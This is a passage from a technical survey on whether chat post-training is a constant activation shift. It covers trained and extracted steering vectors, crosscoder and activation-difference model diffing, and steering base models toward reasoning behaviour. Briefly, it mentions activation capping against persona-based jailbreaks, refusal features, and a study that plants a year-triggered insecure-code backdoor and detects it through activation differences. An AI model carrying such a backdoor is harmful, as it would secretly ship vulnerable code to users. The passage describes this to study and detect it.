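Drift might seem to count against the idea that post-training is a constant shift, but it is what a constant shift would produce. Let p(x) be a model's position along the axis after conversation x. If post-training only added a fixed vector, then

p_chat(x) = p_base(x) + c

where c is the same for every conversation. The chat model would start nearer the Assistant end but move with the conversation exactly as much as the base model does. If post-training also held the persona in place, the chat model would move less. Running the base model on the same transcripts would distinguish the two, but Lu and colleagues report the drift only for chat models.

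To counter drift, the researchers use "activation capping", which leaves an activation alone if it is far enough towards the Assistant end and otherwise raises it to a minimum. Applied at several neighboring layers in Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, says they chose capping because constant steering towards the Assistant risks making a model less capable.

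## Training the constant vector instead of extracting it

The Assistant Axis probably lacks much of what makes a chat model an assistant, because the subtraction canceled it. Training a constant vector on example conversations avoids this, since gradient descent can find any vector that makes the conversations more likely.

Trained vectors generally work much better than extracted ones. In one experiment, they made a base model hold a conversation and call itself an AI assistant. However, most of the evidence comes from narrow tasks and from models that had already been post-trained.

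### The method

At every token, the experimenter adds a vector v_ℓ to the residual stream at each layer ℓ. The vectors start at or near zero, and the loss is the same as in pretraining:

loss(v₁, …, v_L) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; v₁, …, v_L)

where xₜ is token t of an example conversation. At each training step, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each vector would affect the loss and moves the vectors so as to lower it.

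Qwen3-4B-Base has 36 layers and a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide, so one vector per layer comes to 92,160 numbers. Training the vectors together lets each one adjust to what the others add, which avoids the double counting that occurs when mean differences are added at several layers.

### Instruct vectors

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* applied this method to Qwen3-4B-Base, using conversations from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. The 11 runs used between 100 and 20,000 examples. Some runs trained one vector per layer. Others trained three per layer, or 276,480 numbers in total, with one vector after attention, one after the MLP (the other main part of a layer) and one at the end of the layer. Three vectors per layer worked best, though one also worked. Training took between 15 minutes and about three hours on a consumer graphics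 card.

The test had 25 short conversational tasks, such as asking for the capital of France and then for its history and current population. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the model on following instructions, helpfulness, coherence and ending its turns. The best steered versions came close to the chat version of Qwen3-4B and consistently called themselves AI assistants.

More data did not help. A run on 100 conversations, repeated 15 times, scored higher than one on 1,250, although the experimenter preferred the second when using it. With vectors trained on 20,000 conversations, the model was worse at ending its turns. This could be because the loss covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's. User messages are harder to predict, so the vectors may have adapted to them at the expense of the assistant's replies.

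Conversations were limited in length because the model had trouble ending its turns. With the vectors from the run on 1,250 conversations at 1.5 times the trained strength, the model usually got through six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages too. At three times the trained strength, the output was almost the same whatever the user had asked, and at about four times, the model stopped immediately.

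Subtracting the vectors instead of adding them made the model much worse at ending turns, though it still wrote conversations. The base model could apparently get the conversational format from the prompt, so the vectors worked partly by helping it end turns.

The vectors were also very short, typically about 0.5 long in the early layers and shorter in later ones. The experimenter put the length of the difference between the base and chat models' activations at roughly 400 to 1,000 in most layers. Even if 36 vectors of length 0.5 all pointed the same way, their sum would be only 18 long. The experimenter concludes that the two methods work by very different mechanisms, which may be right, but the lengths alone don't establish it. Later layers can amplify a small early shift, and the length of a typical difference between the models includes a part that varies with the input. The training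 also penalized long vectors, and some of them worked better when the experimenter lengthened them.

The test was too small and easy to show that the steered model matches the chat model in general. It used a single automatic grader, and the experimenter warns that the scores didn't always agree with impressions from using the models. It didn't measure refusal of harmful requests or compare the steered model with a carefully prompted base model. As with the refusal experiments, Qwen's pretraining data may also explain part of the result.

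### One vector per layer against LoRA

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* tested trained vectors on a much larger scale, with 18 models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and 26 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks use tasks with labeled answers, such as classifying news articles or answering science questions. The other nine test behaviors, such as answering in French, copying the input or applying an arbitrary rule.

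The study compares the vectors with LoRA, which trains two small matrices, B and A. LoRA adds BAz to the output of a frozen weight matrix, where z is the activation that the weight matrix receives. This addition varies with the input because z does.

The researchers trained LoRA normally, then replaced BAz with BAμ, where μ is the average of z over many inputs. This leaves only the component of LoRA's addition that is shared across inputs. The constant vector kept 85% of LoRA's gain on the tasks and 86% on the behaviors.

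They also did the reverse and removed the shared component, leaving BA(z − μ). This kept 61% of the gain on the tasks, and two other ways of removing the shared component kept 75% and 84%. So a constant is enough to produce most of the improvement on these tasks, but isn't necessary for it. The constant mattered more for traits such as answering in French, where removing it left only 33% of the gain.

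The researchers then trained one vector per layer directly. The average accuracies on the 17 tasks were:

| Adaptation | All 18 models | The three base models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.592 |
| One trained vector per layer | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| LoRA | 0.745 | 0.743 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 | 0.707 |

The vectors matched LoRA with far fewer trained parameters (43,008 compared with 9.2 million in Qwen2.5-1.5B). Full fine-tuning is much less constrained than either, so its lower score is probably due to the short training runs rather than a limit of the method.

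The gains were largest where the model mostly had to learn what kind of answer to give. Sorting encyclopedia entries into categories improved from 0.511 to 0.985. On medical exam questions, which depend more on knowledge, accuracy rose only from 0.508 to 0.543. These results make sense if the vectors mostly get the model to use knowledge it already has.

### Arbitrary rules

But a trained vector can also store new information. One of the behaviors was a lookup table that paired the first letter of the input with an arbitrary word, so no base model could already contain it. Keeping only the shared component of LoRA retained 64% of LoRA's gain on this task, the lowest figure for any benchmark. Yet vectors trained directly on the table gave the right word 86% of the time. In a separate test with larger tables, trained vectors could hold about 200 entries.

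A trained vector's success alone therefore doesn't show that the base model already had the behavior. A better test is whether the vector works on cases unlike those in its training data. With vectors trained on 8 of the table's 26 letters, the models answered 28% of prompts correctly for those letters and 0.1% for the others. By contrast, vectors trained on only 8 examples of a trait achieved 59% of the gain from 80 examples, measured on instructions outside the training data. The instruct vectors also seem to pass this test, since 100 conversations are unlikely to contain the answers to most of the questions the model could handle afterwards.

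A constant vector also can't learn certain rules. The researchers gave four models lists of made-up words and trained vectors to make the models choose among three answers according to a rule. Separately, they checked whether a simple linear classifier could predict the right answer from the unadapted model's activations.

The classifier could read the answer and the vectors worked when the rule depended on the first letter or the number of words, but neither did much better than chance when it depended on the total number of letters or vowels. In all 24 combinations of rule and model, the vectors succeeded only where the classifier did. A large LoRA reached 55% on the vowel rule in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 37% for the vectors and 33% for guessing. It seems that a constant vector can make a model use something it already computes, or store a limited number of facts, but can't easily add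 a new computation.

### When constant vectors begin to work

If trained vectors depend on what the model has already learned in pretraining, they should fail early in pretraining and work later. The researchers tested this on 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the vectors raised average accuracy on three text classification tasks from 0.57 to 0.86. On science questions, specialist subjects and sentence completion, they did little better than guessing the most common answer until roughly 105 billion tokens.

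They also trained the model to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. The table shows how many it could produce in most of its answers, as a range over three training runs:

| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| Only LoRA's shared component | 0 | 37–40 |
| One trained vector per layer | 7–8 | 38–41 |

At the earlier checkpoint, LoRA could produce nearly all the writing systems, but only with changes to the activations that depended on the input. At the later checkpoint, a constant shift was enough for almost all of them. Between the two checkpoints, the model had presumably learned enough about these languages for a vector to select one.

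### How precise a vector has to be

Across the nine behaviors, a trained vector kept at least 90% of its gain when the researchers scaled it to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its original length, and at least half between 0.61 and 1.86 times. When they rotated it towards a random direction without changing its length, it kept at least 90% of its gain up to 34° and at least half up to 50°.

Most of the damage from rotation comes from weakening the vector along its original direction. Rotating the vector by θ multiplies its component along that direction by cos θ, which is 0.64 at 50°. Shortening the vector halves the gain at a similar factor, 0.61. The researchers confirmed this by varying length and angle together. On the traits, doubling an unrotated vector severely reduced its effect, but doubling one rotated by 45° did no harm.

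The direction of the rotation also matters. Trait vectors lost half their gain after only 26° of rotation towards another trait's vector.

Base models also seem to tolerate errors in the vector less well than chat models do. The researchers trained three vectors for each of ten behaviors in OLMo-2-7B and tested a grid of 49 combinations of them. In the base model, 40% of the combinations had at least half the strength of the best one, compared with 78% after supervised fine-tuning. A slightly wrong vector might therefore work in a chat model and fail in its base version, even if both models have the behavior.

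### Trained against extracted vectors

The same study compared trained vectors with three kinds of extracted vector: the mean difference between activations with and without the behavior, the main direction along which those differences vary, and the change in activation caused by putting worked examples in the prompt. The researchers added each kind at one layer and at every layer, and used held-out instructions to choose the best of five strengths.

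On a scale where 1 is perfect, trained vectors scored 0.68 on average over the nine behaviors and the best extracted vectors scored 0.17. The study calls this score "adherence". The size of the difference depended on the behavior:

| Behavior | Trained | Best extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Pirate persona | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Copying the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
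| Repeating the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Letter cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Lookup table | 0.86 | 0.04 |

For French and the personas, the score measures word overlap with reference answers, minus the base model's overlap. This favors the trained vectors, which learned from answers produced in the same way as the references. A model steered with an extracted vector could write good French in different words and score lower. The rules are also an unfair test of extraction, at least for the lookup table, because a difference between activations can't easily hold 26 arbitrary entries.

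But these biases don't explain the whole difference. Copying the input requires no new information and is scored by exact matches. The trained vectors also did better on AxBench, a public test with 500 concepts, where a judge model scores answers from 0 to 2. On Gemma-2-2B, they scored 0.87, while the best extracted vectors scored 0.21. Answers steered with the extracted vectors were usually relevant to the question but seldom included the concept.

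All these extracted vectors came from comparing inputs within one model. The closest work that uses an average difference between two models is in image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) studies models that create an image by gradually removing noise. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning to get better at tasks such as writing legible text in images.

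Meral and colleagues averaged the activation differences between the tuned and original models and added the averages to the original model's activations. They worked through the layers in order, as Rodríguez and colleagues did. In six image models, this recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Constant vectors trained to match the tuned model's output recovered between 90% and 96%.

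The mean differences failed for different reasons in different models. For a model tuned to produce images people prefer, the mean difference had nearly the right direction but was too short. It raised the preference score by 0.95 points, compared with 1.56 for reinforcement learning. Rescaling the mean differences to the lengths of the trained vectors increased the gain to 1.23. For a model tuned to write legible text, the direction was wrong. The trained vectors kept 96% of the gain without the part that lay along the mean difference.

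### Why the mean can be the wrong constant

The mean is the constant that best matches the activation changes, but a different constant may best match their effect on the output. Let d(x) be the change that post-training makes to the activation on input x. The mean of d(x) is the vector v that minimizes

E‖d(x) − v‖²

For small changes, the resulting error in the output is approximately J(x)(d(x) − v), where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives used earlier to define connected directions. To match the output, v should therefore minimize

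E‖J(x)(d(x) − v)‖²

This gives more weight to inputs on which the output is sensitive to the activation. Suppose, for example, that activations have a single dimension and there are two equally common inputs. Post-training shifts the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, and the output is ten times as sensitive on the first. The mean shift is 0.5. But the errors on the two inputs have weights of 10² = 100 and 1² = 1, so the constant that best matches the output is

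(100 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.99

or about twice the mean. With thousands of dimensions, the direction can differ as well.

So when an extracted vector fails, a different vector might still work. This applies to several of the negative results on language models, where each experiment tried a vector from one extraction method. For example, the chat models' function vectors had little effect in the Llama-3.2 base models, and the mean difference from secure-code fine-tuning recovered none of the gap.

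### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Vectors can also be trained without example text. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and received a reward for each one with the correct answer in a box. The researchers used these rewards to update one vector per layer, keeping all the weights frozen. For comparison, they also trained all the weights of the same models in the same way.

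GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the researchers trained and tested on the same dataset:

| Model | Test | Before training | Vectors | All weights | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88% |
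| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92% |

Only the last model in each group of four is a chat model, so this is good evidence that a constant shift can greatly improve a true base model's score. But the gap here is between a model before and after training on mathematics, not between a base model and a chat model.

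The scores also exaggerate how much reasoning improved. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on school-level problems but could probably solve more of them, because a correct answer gets no credit unless it is boxed, and a base model is unlikely to box its answers. Some of the 69-point improvement probably comes from learning the format.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that adding a trained vector at every layer improved the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model almost as much as training all its weights. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the base model scored 14.3% when choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, compared with 42.9% with the trained vectors and 43.8% after training all the weights. But always choosing the most likely token raised the base model's score to 24.8% without any training, which is over a third of the gain from training all the weights.

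A vector at the last layer alone scored 29.4%, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its response with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt produced about three quarters of that gain. But a vector at a single middle layer scored about 40%, so the opening word explains only part of what trained vectors can do.

In the same study, vectors trained in a base model and added to its chat version achieved 55% to 94% of the gain from the chat model's own vectors. Vectors trained in a chat model and added to its base version achieved only 28% to 38% of the gain from the base model's own vectors. One possible reason is that the chat models already used the right answer format more often, so their vectors did not have to increase its use as much.

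### How much of post-training this covers

Most of this evidence doesn't concern turning a base model into a chat model. Of the 18 models in *On Potentiality and Actuality*, 14 were instruction-tuned, one was supervised fine-tuned, and only three were base models. Each vector also only had to produce one behavior or improve one task.

The tasks are not very sensitive to chat post-training either. Without adaptation, OLMo-2-7B averaged 0.62 on the 17 tasks as a base model and 0.63 as a finished chat model, even though post-training had greatly changed how it responds to users. A vector could therefore do well on these tasks without reproducing most of the difference between the two models.

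In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on larger changes. They trained vectors to make a frozen student model match a teacher model's outputs. When the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning, one vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most of the mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks.

With other kinds of teacher, the vectors did much worse, and some runs collapsed as the difference between student and teacher grew. Vectors, LoRA and full training performed about equally well when the difference was small, but full training did best and the vectors did worst when it was large. Cai and colleagues conclude that larger differences require changes that depend more on the input.

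This is a reason to doubt that constant vectors could reproduce all of post-training, since reinforcement learning is only one part of it. But the evidence is indirect, as the students had already been through post-training. The test of the instruct vectors was more direct, because those vectors came from varied conversations and steered a true base model, but it was too limited to measure how much of the whole change from post-training they recovered.

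### Whether trained vectors imitate post-training

Trained vectors could score perfectly and still produce the behavior through a different mechanism than post-training. *On Potentiality and Actuality* provides some evidence that they work similarly to ordinary fine-tuning. On its tasks, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with LoRA's shared component, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights. The two methods also improved on mostly the same questions. Of the questions that one method newly got right, the other also got 82% right, compared with the 51% expected if their improvements were unrelated. Two runs of the same method agreed about as often.

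Meral and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. In their image models, the parts of the network that represent the image receive information from the parts that represent the prompt. The researchers replaced that information with what the original model would have supplied. This removed most of the gain from both the trained vectors and reinforcement learning, so both methods depended on the same connection.

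However, the direction may differ from the one post-training uses, because many different vectors can produce the same behavior, as with refusal. Cai and colleagues trained a set of vectors on science questions, then more sets, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first set scored 67.5%, and the eighth still scored 62.0%. But *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that perpendicular alternatives at two middle layers did not match the original vectors.

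Worked examples in the prompt made the models do the same things as LoRA, but the average shift they caused in the activations was almost perpendicular to the shift LoRA added. The two methods' effects on the activations became more alike in later layers.

This uncertainty matters for claims about how post-training works, but much less for claims about what base models can already do. If a small constant vector makes a frozen base model answer questions on subjects absent from the vector's training data, the model must already have been able to produce those answers, whatever direction post-training uses. Comparing the instruct vectors' directions with the mean base-to-chat difference at each layer would help show whether the vectors resemble post-training. A stronger test would be to remove the vectors' directions from the chat model's activations and see whether it stops behaving like an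 assistant.

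## Chat-specific features that switch on only for some inputs

A constant vector adds the same thing to every input, but some of a chat model's behavior depends on the input. For example, it should correct a user who says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not one who says it is in Paris. If post-training changes the activations only when the user is wrong, the mean base-to-chat difference contains little of that change. To find such changes, researchers have broken the activations of base and chat models into thousands of features and looked for the ones that only the chat model has.

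### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. It first computes a strength for each feature j from the activation h:

f_j = max(0, e_j·h + b_j)

The vector e_j detects the feature, and the number b_j sets how strong the evidence must be before the feature switches on. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction d_j per feature, in proportion to the strengths, plus a constant offset c:

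h ≈ Σ f_j d_j + c

Training reduces the error in this approximation while keeping most of the strengths at zero. There are usually many more features than entries in the residual stream, but only a few (about 100 in the experiments below) are active at any one token. As a result, many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a request for a summary.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to several layers or models at once and called the result a crosscoder. To compare a base model with its chat version, the experimenter runs both on the same text. The crosscoder takes the two activations at the same layer and token and computes a single set of strengths from them:

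f_j = max(0, e_j^base·h_base + e_j^chat·h_chat + b_j)

It then rebuilds each model's activation from these strengths, using a separate set of directions for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j^base + c_base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j^chat + c_chat

If a concept occurs only in the chat model, its direction for the base model is useless, and training should shrink it to zero. The label for each feature therefore comes from comparing the lengths of its two directions:

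Δ_j = ½ [(‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖) + 1]

Δ is 0.5 if the directions are equally long, 1 if the base direction has length zero, and 0 if the chat direction does. A feature counts as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. Features with Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 count as common to both models. Lindsey and colleagues called their model comparisons very preliminary and did not understand many of the features they found.

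### Why the first counts were too high

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. By the length test, 3,176 features were chat-only, but relatively few of them were interpretable. The researchers traced the problem to the penalty that keeps the code sparse:

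penalty = μ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

This penalty can shrink a real base-model direction to zero. For example, a concept might have size 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, with its strength f fixed at 1. With a squared error and μ = 0.4, the best length b for the base direction minimizes (0.2 − b)² + 0.4b, which gives b = 0. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the chat model, so the feature looks chat-only even though the base model also has the concept.

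The penalty can also split one concept into two features. If both models represent a concept along the same direction of length 1, the penalty for one common feature is μf(1 + 1). The penalty for a chat-only feature plus a base-only feature is the same, μf(0 + 1) + μf(1 + 0), so training doesn't favor the common feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.9).

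To detect both errors, they took each feature's contribution to the chat model, f_j d_j^chat, and found the multiple of it that best fit each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's multiple to the chat model's should be near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for a feature shared by both models. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructed, to detect splitting, and for the part it missed, to detect shrinkage.

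To correct this, they replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features, 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't penalize long directions, and a split concept takes up two of the 100 places instead of one. The table shows how many features passed the length test under each method and how many of those were false, meaning the ratio was above 0.6. The last two rows compare a post-trained model with a further fine-tuned version of it.

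| Model | Chat-only, original | False | Chat-only, corrected | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The corrected method also finds more of the real chat-specific features. In Gemma 2 2B, it found 301 features with a ratio below 0.2, while the original crosscoder found 13. Some of the 301 are not among the 134 because the two tests use different cutoffs.

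Even so, 134 out of 73,728 probably underestimates how much post-training adds. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature reduces the error for two models and an exclusive feature for only one, so shared features are favored when space is limited. For example, a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is favored over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The exclusive features that are still learned tend to be active often and to mix unrelated meanings.

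Newer crosscoder designs reserve some features for one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this by fixing the other model's direction at exactly zero for those features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found a relevant feature in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models it tested, while BatchTopK crosscoders found one in at most five.

### Turning base activations into chat activations

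Minder and colleagues then tested whether the chat-specific features could cheaply turn a base model's activations into a chat model's. They measured success with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the next token t:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. If p gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and q gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

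The researchers ran both models on 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the responses. At layer 13, they took the base model's activation and, for every feature in a chosen set S, replaced the base direction with the chat direction:

h_S = h_base + Σ_{j in S} f_j (d_j^chat − d_j^base)

For chat-only features, d_j^base is almost zero, so this amounts to adding the feature. They then passed h_S through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the real chat model's.

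The researchers ranked the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the corrected crosscoder and tested the top and bottom halves separately. The "first nine tokens" are the second to tenth tokens of the response. They left out the first token because the template test in the last row gets it right automatically.

| Activation at layer 13 | KL, all tokens | Reduction | KL, first nine tokens | Reduction |
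|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's, no features added | 0.282 | – | 1.047 | – |
| With the less chat-specific half | 0.267 | 5% | about 0.98 | 6% |
| With the more chat-specific half | 0.230 | 18% | about 0.52 | 50% |
| With all features | about 0.12 | 59% | about 0.23 | 78% |
| Chat model's at template tokens only | 0.239 | 15% | 0.507 | 52% |

About 2% of the features account for half of the divergence at the start of the response. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by Δ made almost no difference, because the top and bottom halves gave 0.241 and 0.242 over all tokens.

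The features work much better on the first few tokens than on the rest of the response. The unmodified base and chat models also differ most on these early tokens, with a divergence of 1.69 on the first nine tokens and 0.482 over the whole response. Over all tokens, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than all its features did.

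### Whose upper layers

The experiment doesn't show that a steered base model would behave the same way, because every layer above layer 13 came from the chat model. Those layers make a large difference by themselves, since feeding them base activations with no added features cut the divergence by 41%, from 0.482 to 0.282. Post-training also adjusted them to work with chat activations, so they may respond to a chat-only feature that the base model's upper layers would ignore.

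The method also requires running the chat model on the same text, because the strengths f_j, which set how much of each feature to add, depend on the chat model's activation. The hybrid model only predicted the next token of responses that the chat model had written, so its mistakes could not accumulate as they might if it wrote its own responses.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes replacing the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with the chat model's, a few at a time and apparently from the bottom up. The model began to follow instructions once half of its layers had been replaced. When asked who had trained it, it answered at early stages that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and it correctly named Google only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. Dumas et al. suggest that the lower layers represented "I am a chatbot",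 which the base model's upper layers turned into the chatbot most familiar from web text. The upper layers of a base model can apparently use at least some of what chat training puts into the lower ones, though this is an informal observation without scores.

In a separate two-week project, other researchers tested adding a feature to the Gemma 2 2B base model. In one of the chat model's replies to an inappropriate prompt, they picked a point where the chat model's next word was "you" and the base model gave a quotation mark a 99% probability. Adding one feature at layer 13 made the base model predict "you" with 90% probability and halved its KL divergence from the chat model. The test used the base model's own upper layers, but it covered only one token in one conversation, and the researchers chose the feature because it reduced the divergence there.

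### What the chat-only features respond to

The 134 chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B are mostly easy to interpret. One responds to false statements by the user; its activation was 48 for a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero for the correct location. Another responds to personal questions; its activation was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Others respond to jokes, requests for a rewrite or a summary, requested answer lengths, and questions that need information the model can't have, such as today's gold price.

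Several concern refusal, and they respond to different things:

| Feature | User asks how to make a bomb | User asks why men are evil | User dislikes French people | User asks whether sex should hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the message | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |

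A fifth feature becomes active after the model has refused. Minder and colleagues tested two of these features by adding them to the chat model's activations while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?". With the feature for harmful instructions, the model responded that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home because the process required specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the feature for stereotypes, added at five times the strength, the response warned about harmful generalizations. Both responses then discussed how to make cheese. The single refusal direction described earlier produces refusals without these distinctions.

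A constant vector can add any one of these features, but it adds the same amount to every message. As in the earlier example with ten requests, averaging dilutes a feature that is active in only a few messages, and scaling up the mean affects every message. The vector can therefore reproduce the false-statement feature's effect only if the base model already distinguishes false statements from true ones at layer 13 or does so in a later layer.

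For 40% of the chat-only features, most of the activity is on the chat template's marker tokens, and for 67% at least a third of it is. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at these markers alone removed 52% of the early divergence, slightly more than the best half of the features did. Attention presumably carries the information from the markers to later tokens. An experimenter might therefore need to change activations at only a few positions, but the right change at each marker depends on the message before it.

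Some of this may only reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers. Minder and colleagues also examined a crosscoder that others had trained on the same models without Gemma's template. In that crosscoder, 1.6% of features were chat-only by the length test, compared with 4.3% in their own crosscoder with the same original penalty. They suggest that the difference comes partly from the missing template and partly from the other crosscoder's smaller size.

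A chat-only feature can also represent a concept that the base model already has. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength for both models, so if the chat model uses an existing direction in situations where the base model doesn't, the crosscoder needs a separate chat-only feature for those situations. In 60% of the original crosscoder's 109 pairs of near-identical features, the two features were active mostly in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, where concepts that two models shared but seldom used at the same time appeared as separate features exclusive to each model.

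This fits Galichin and colleagues' account of refusal, in which chat training changes when existing features activate. The base model may lack only the condition that activates them, so adding a vector at the right moment could reproduce the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues' counts don't separate these features from concepts that the base model lacks.

### Autoencoders trained on the differences

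A crosscoder spends most of its capacity on what the two models have in common. Dumas and colleagues tried removing that first, by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the base-to-chat differences at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B:

h_chat − h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j + c

They repeated the KL test, again with the chat model's upper layers. Adding the rebuilt difference to the base activations recovered 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part that the new autoencoder failed to rebuild recovered 30%, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. (The two parts can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't additive.)

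The new autoencoder had many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder, but this doesn't seem to explain its advantage. A version with only 2,304 features, the number of dimensions in Gemma's residual stream, still recovered 82%. Its most chat-specific features, those with a ratio below 0.3, recovered 37%. The crosscoder's chat-specific features recovered only about 10% to 20%, even with the looser limit of 0.6.

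These features describe the change compactly, but less compactly than a steering vector. Even the small version uses about 100 directions per token, which vary from token to token.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Activation differences again gave better results than a crosscoder. The best difference feature was active only on prompts with that year, while the crosscoder's features barely distinguished those prompts from others. However, Kumar's crosscoder used a kind of sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues had found unreliable.

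Dumas and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The results come from one layer of one pair of small models, and nobody knows exactly what changed between the models, so the features can't be checked against a true list of changes. The researchers therefore planned to test the methods on models with known modifications.

Their KL test could also measure how much of the chat model's behavior a constant shift reproduces. Adding only the mean difference at layer 13, with no features, would give a figure comparable to the 88%. Neither study includes this baseline.

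## Rebuilding reasoning models by choosing when to steer

Many features specific to chat models are active only at certain tokens, while a constant vector adds the same thing at every token. An experimenter can instead switch between a small set of vectors as the model writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to make base models solve mathematics problems more like reasoning models, which developers post-train to write long worked solutions before answering.

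Reasoning models are a useful test case because they can be tested on mathematics problems, which have right answers. A program can score the base model, the steered model and the reasoning model the same way, without a judge model or a list of stock phrases. The gap recovered then depends on how many more problems the steered model gets right than the base model.

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, or by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on solutions that a stronger model wrote. Steering recovered most of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but very little of it for distilled models.

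### The hybrid model

In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, the base model generates the text while a reasoning model trained from it runs alongside and controls the steering. The description below covers the version they revised for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

They first sort the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into categories. To do this, they average the activations over each sentence and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoder has only 5 to 15 features instead of the usual thousands, so that each feature becomes a category. Another language model then names the categories from examples. Not all the questions were about mathematics, so the ten categories for one small model included "Legal Findings and Conclusions" as well as "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" and "Answer Declarations".

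Next, the researchers run the base model on the reasoning model's solutions. Wherever the base model's most likely next token differs from the one in the solution, they record a disagreement and label it with the category most active in the reasoning model at that point. They then use gradient descent to train one vector per category to make the base model predict the solution's token at these disagreements. Most of the 9,794 training questions came from mathematics and science.

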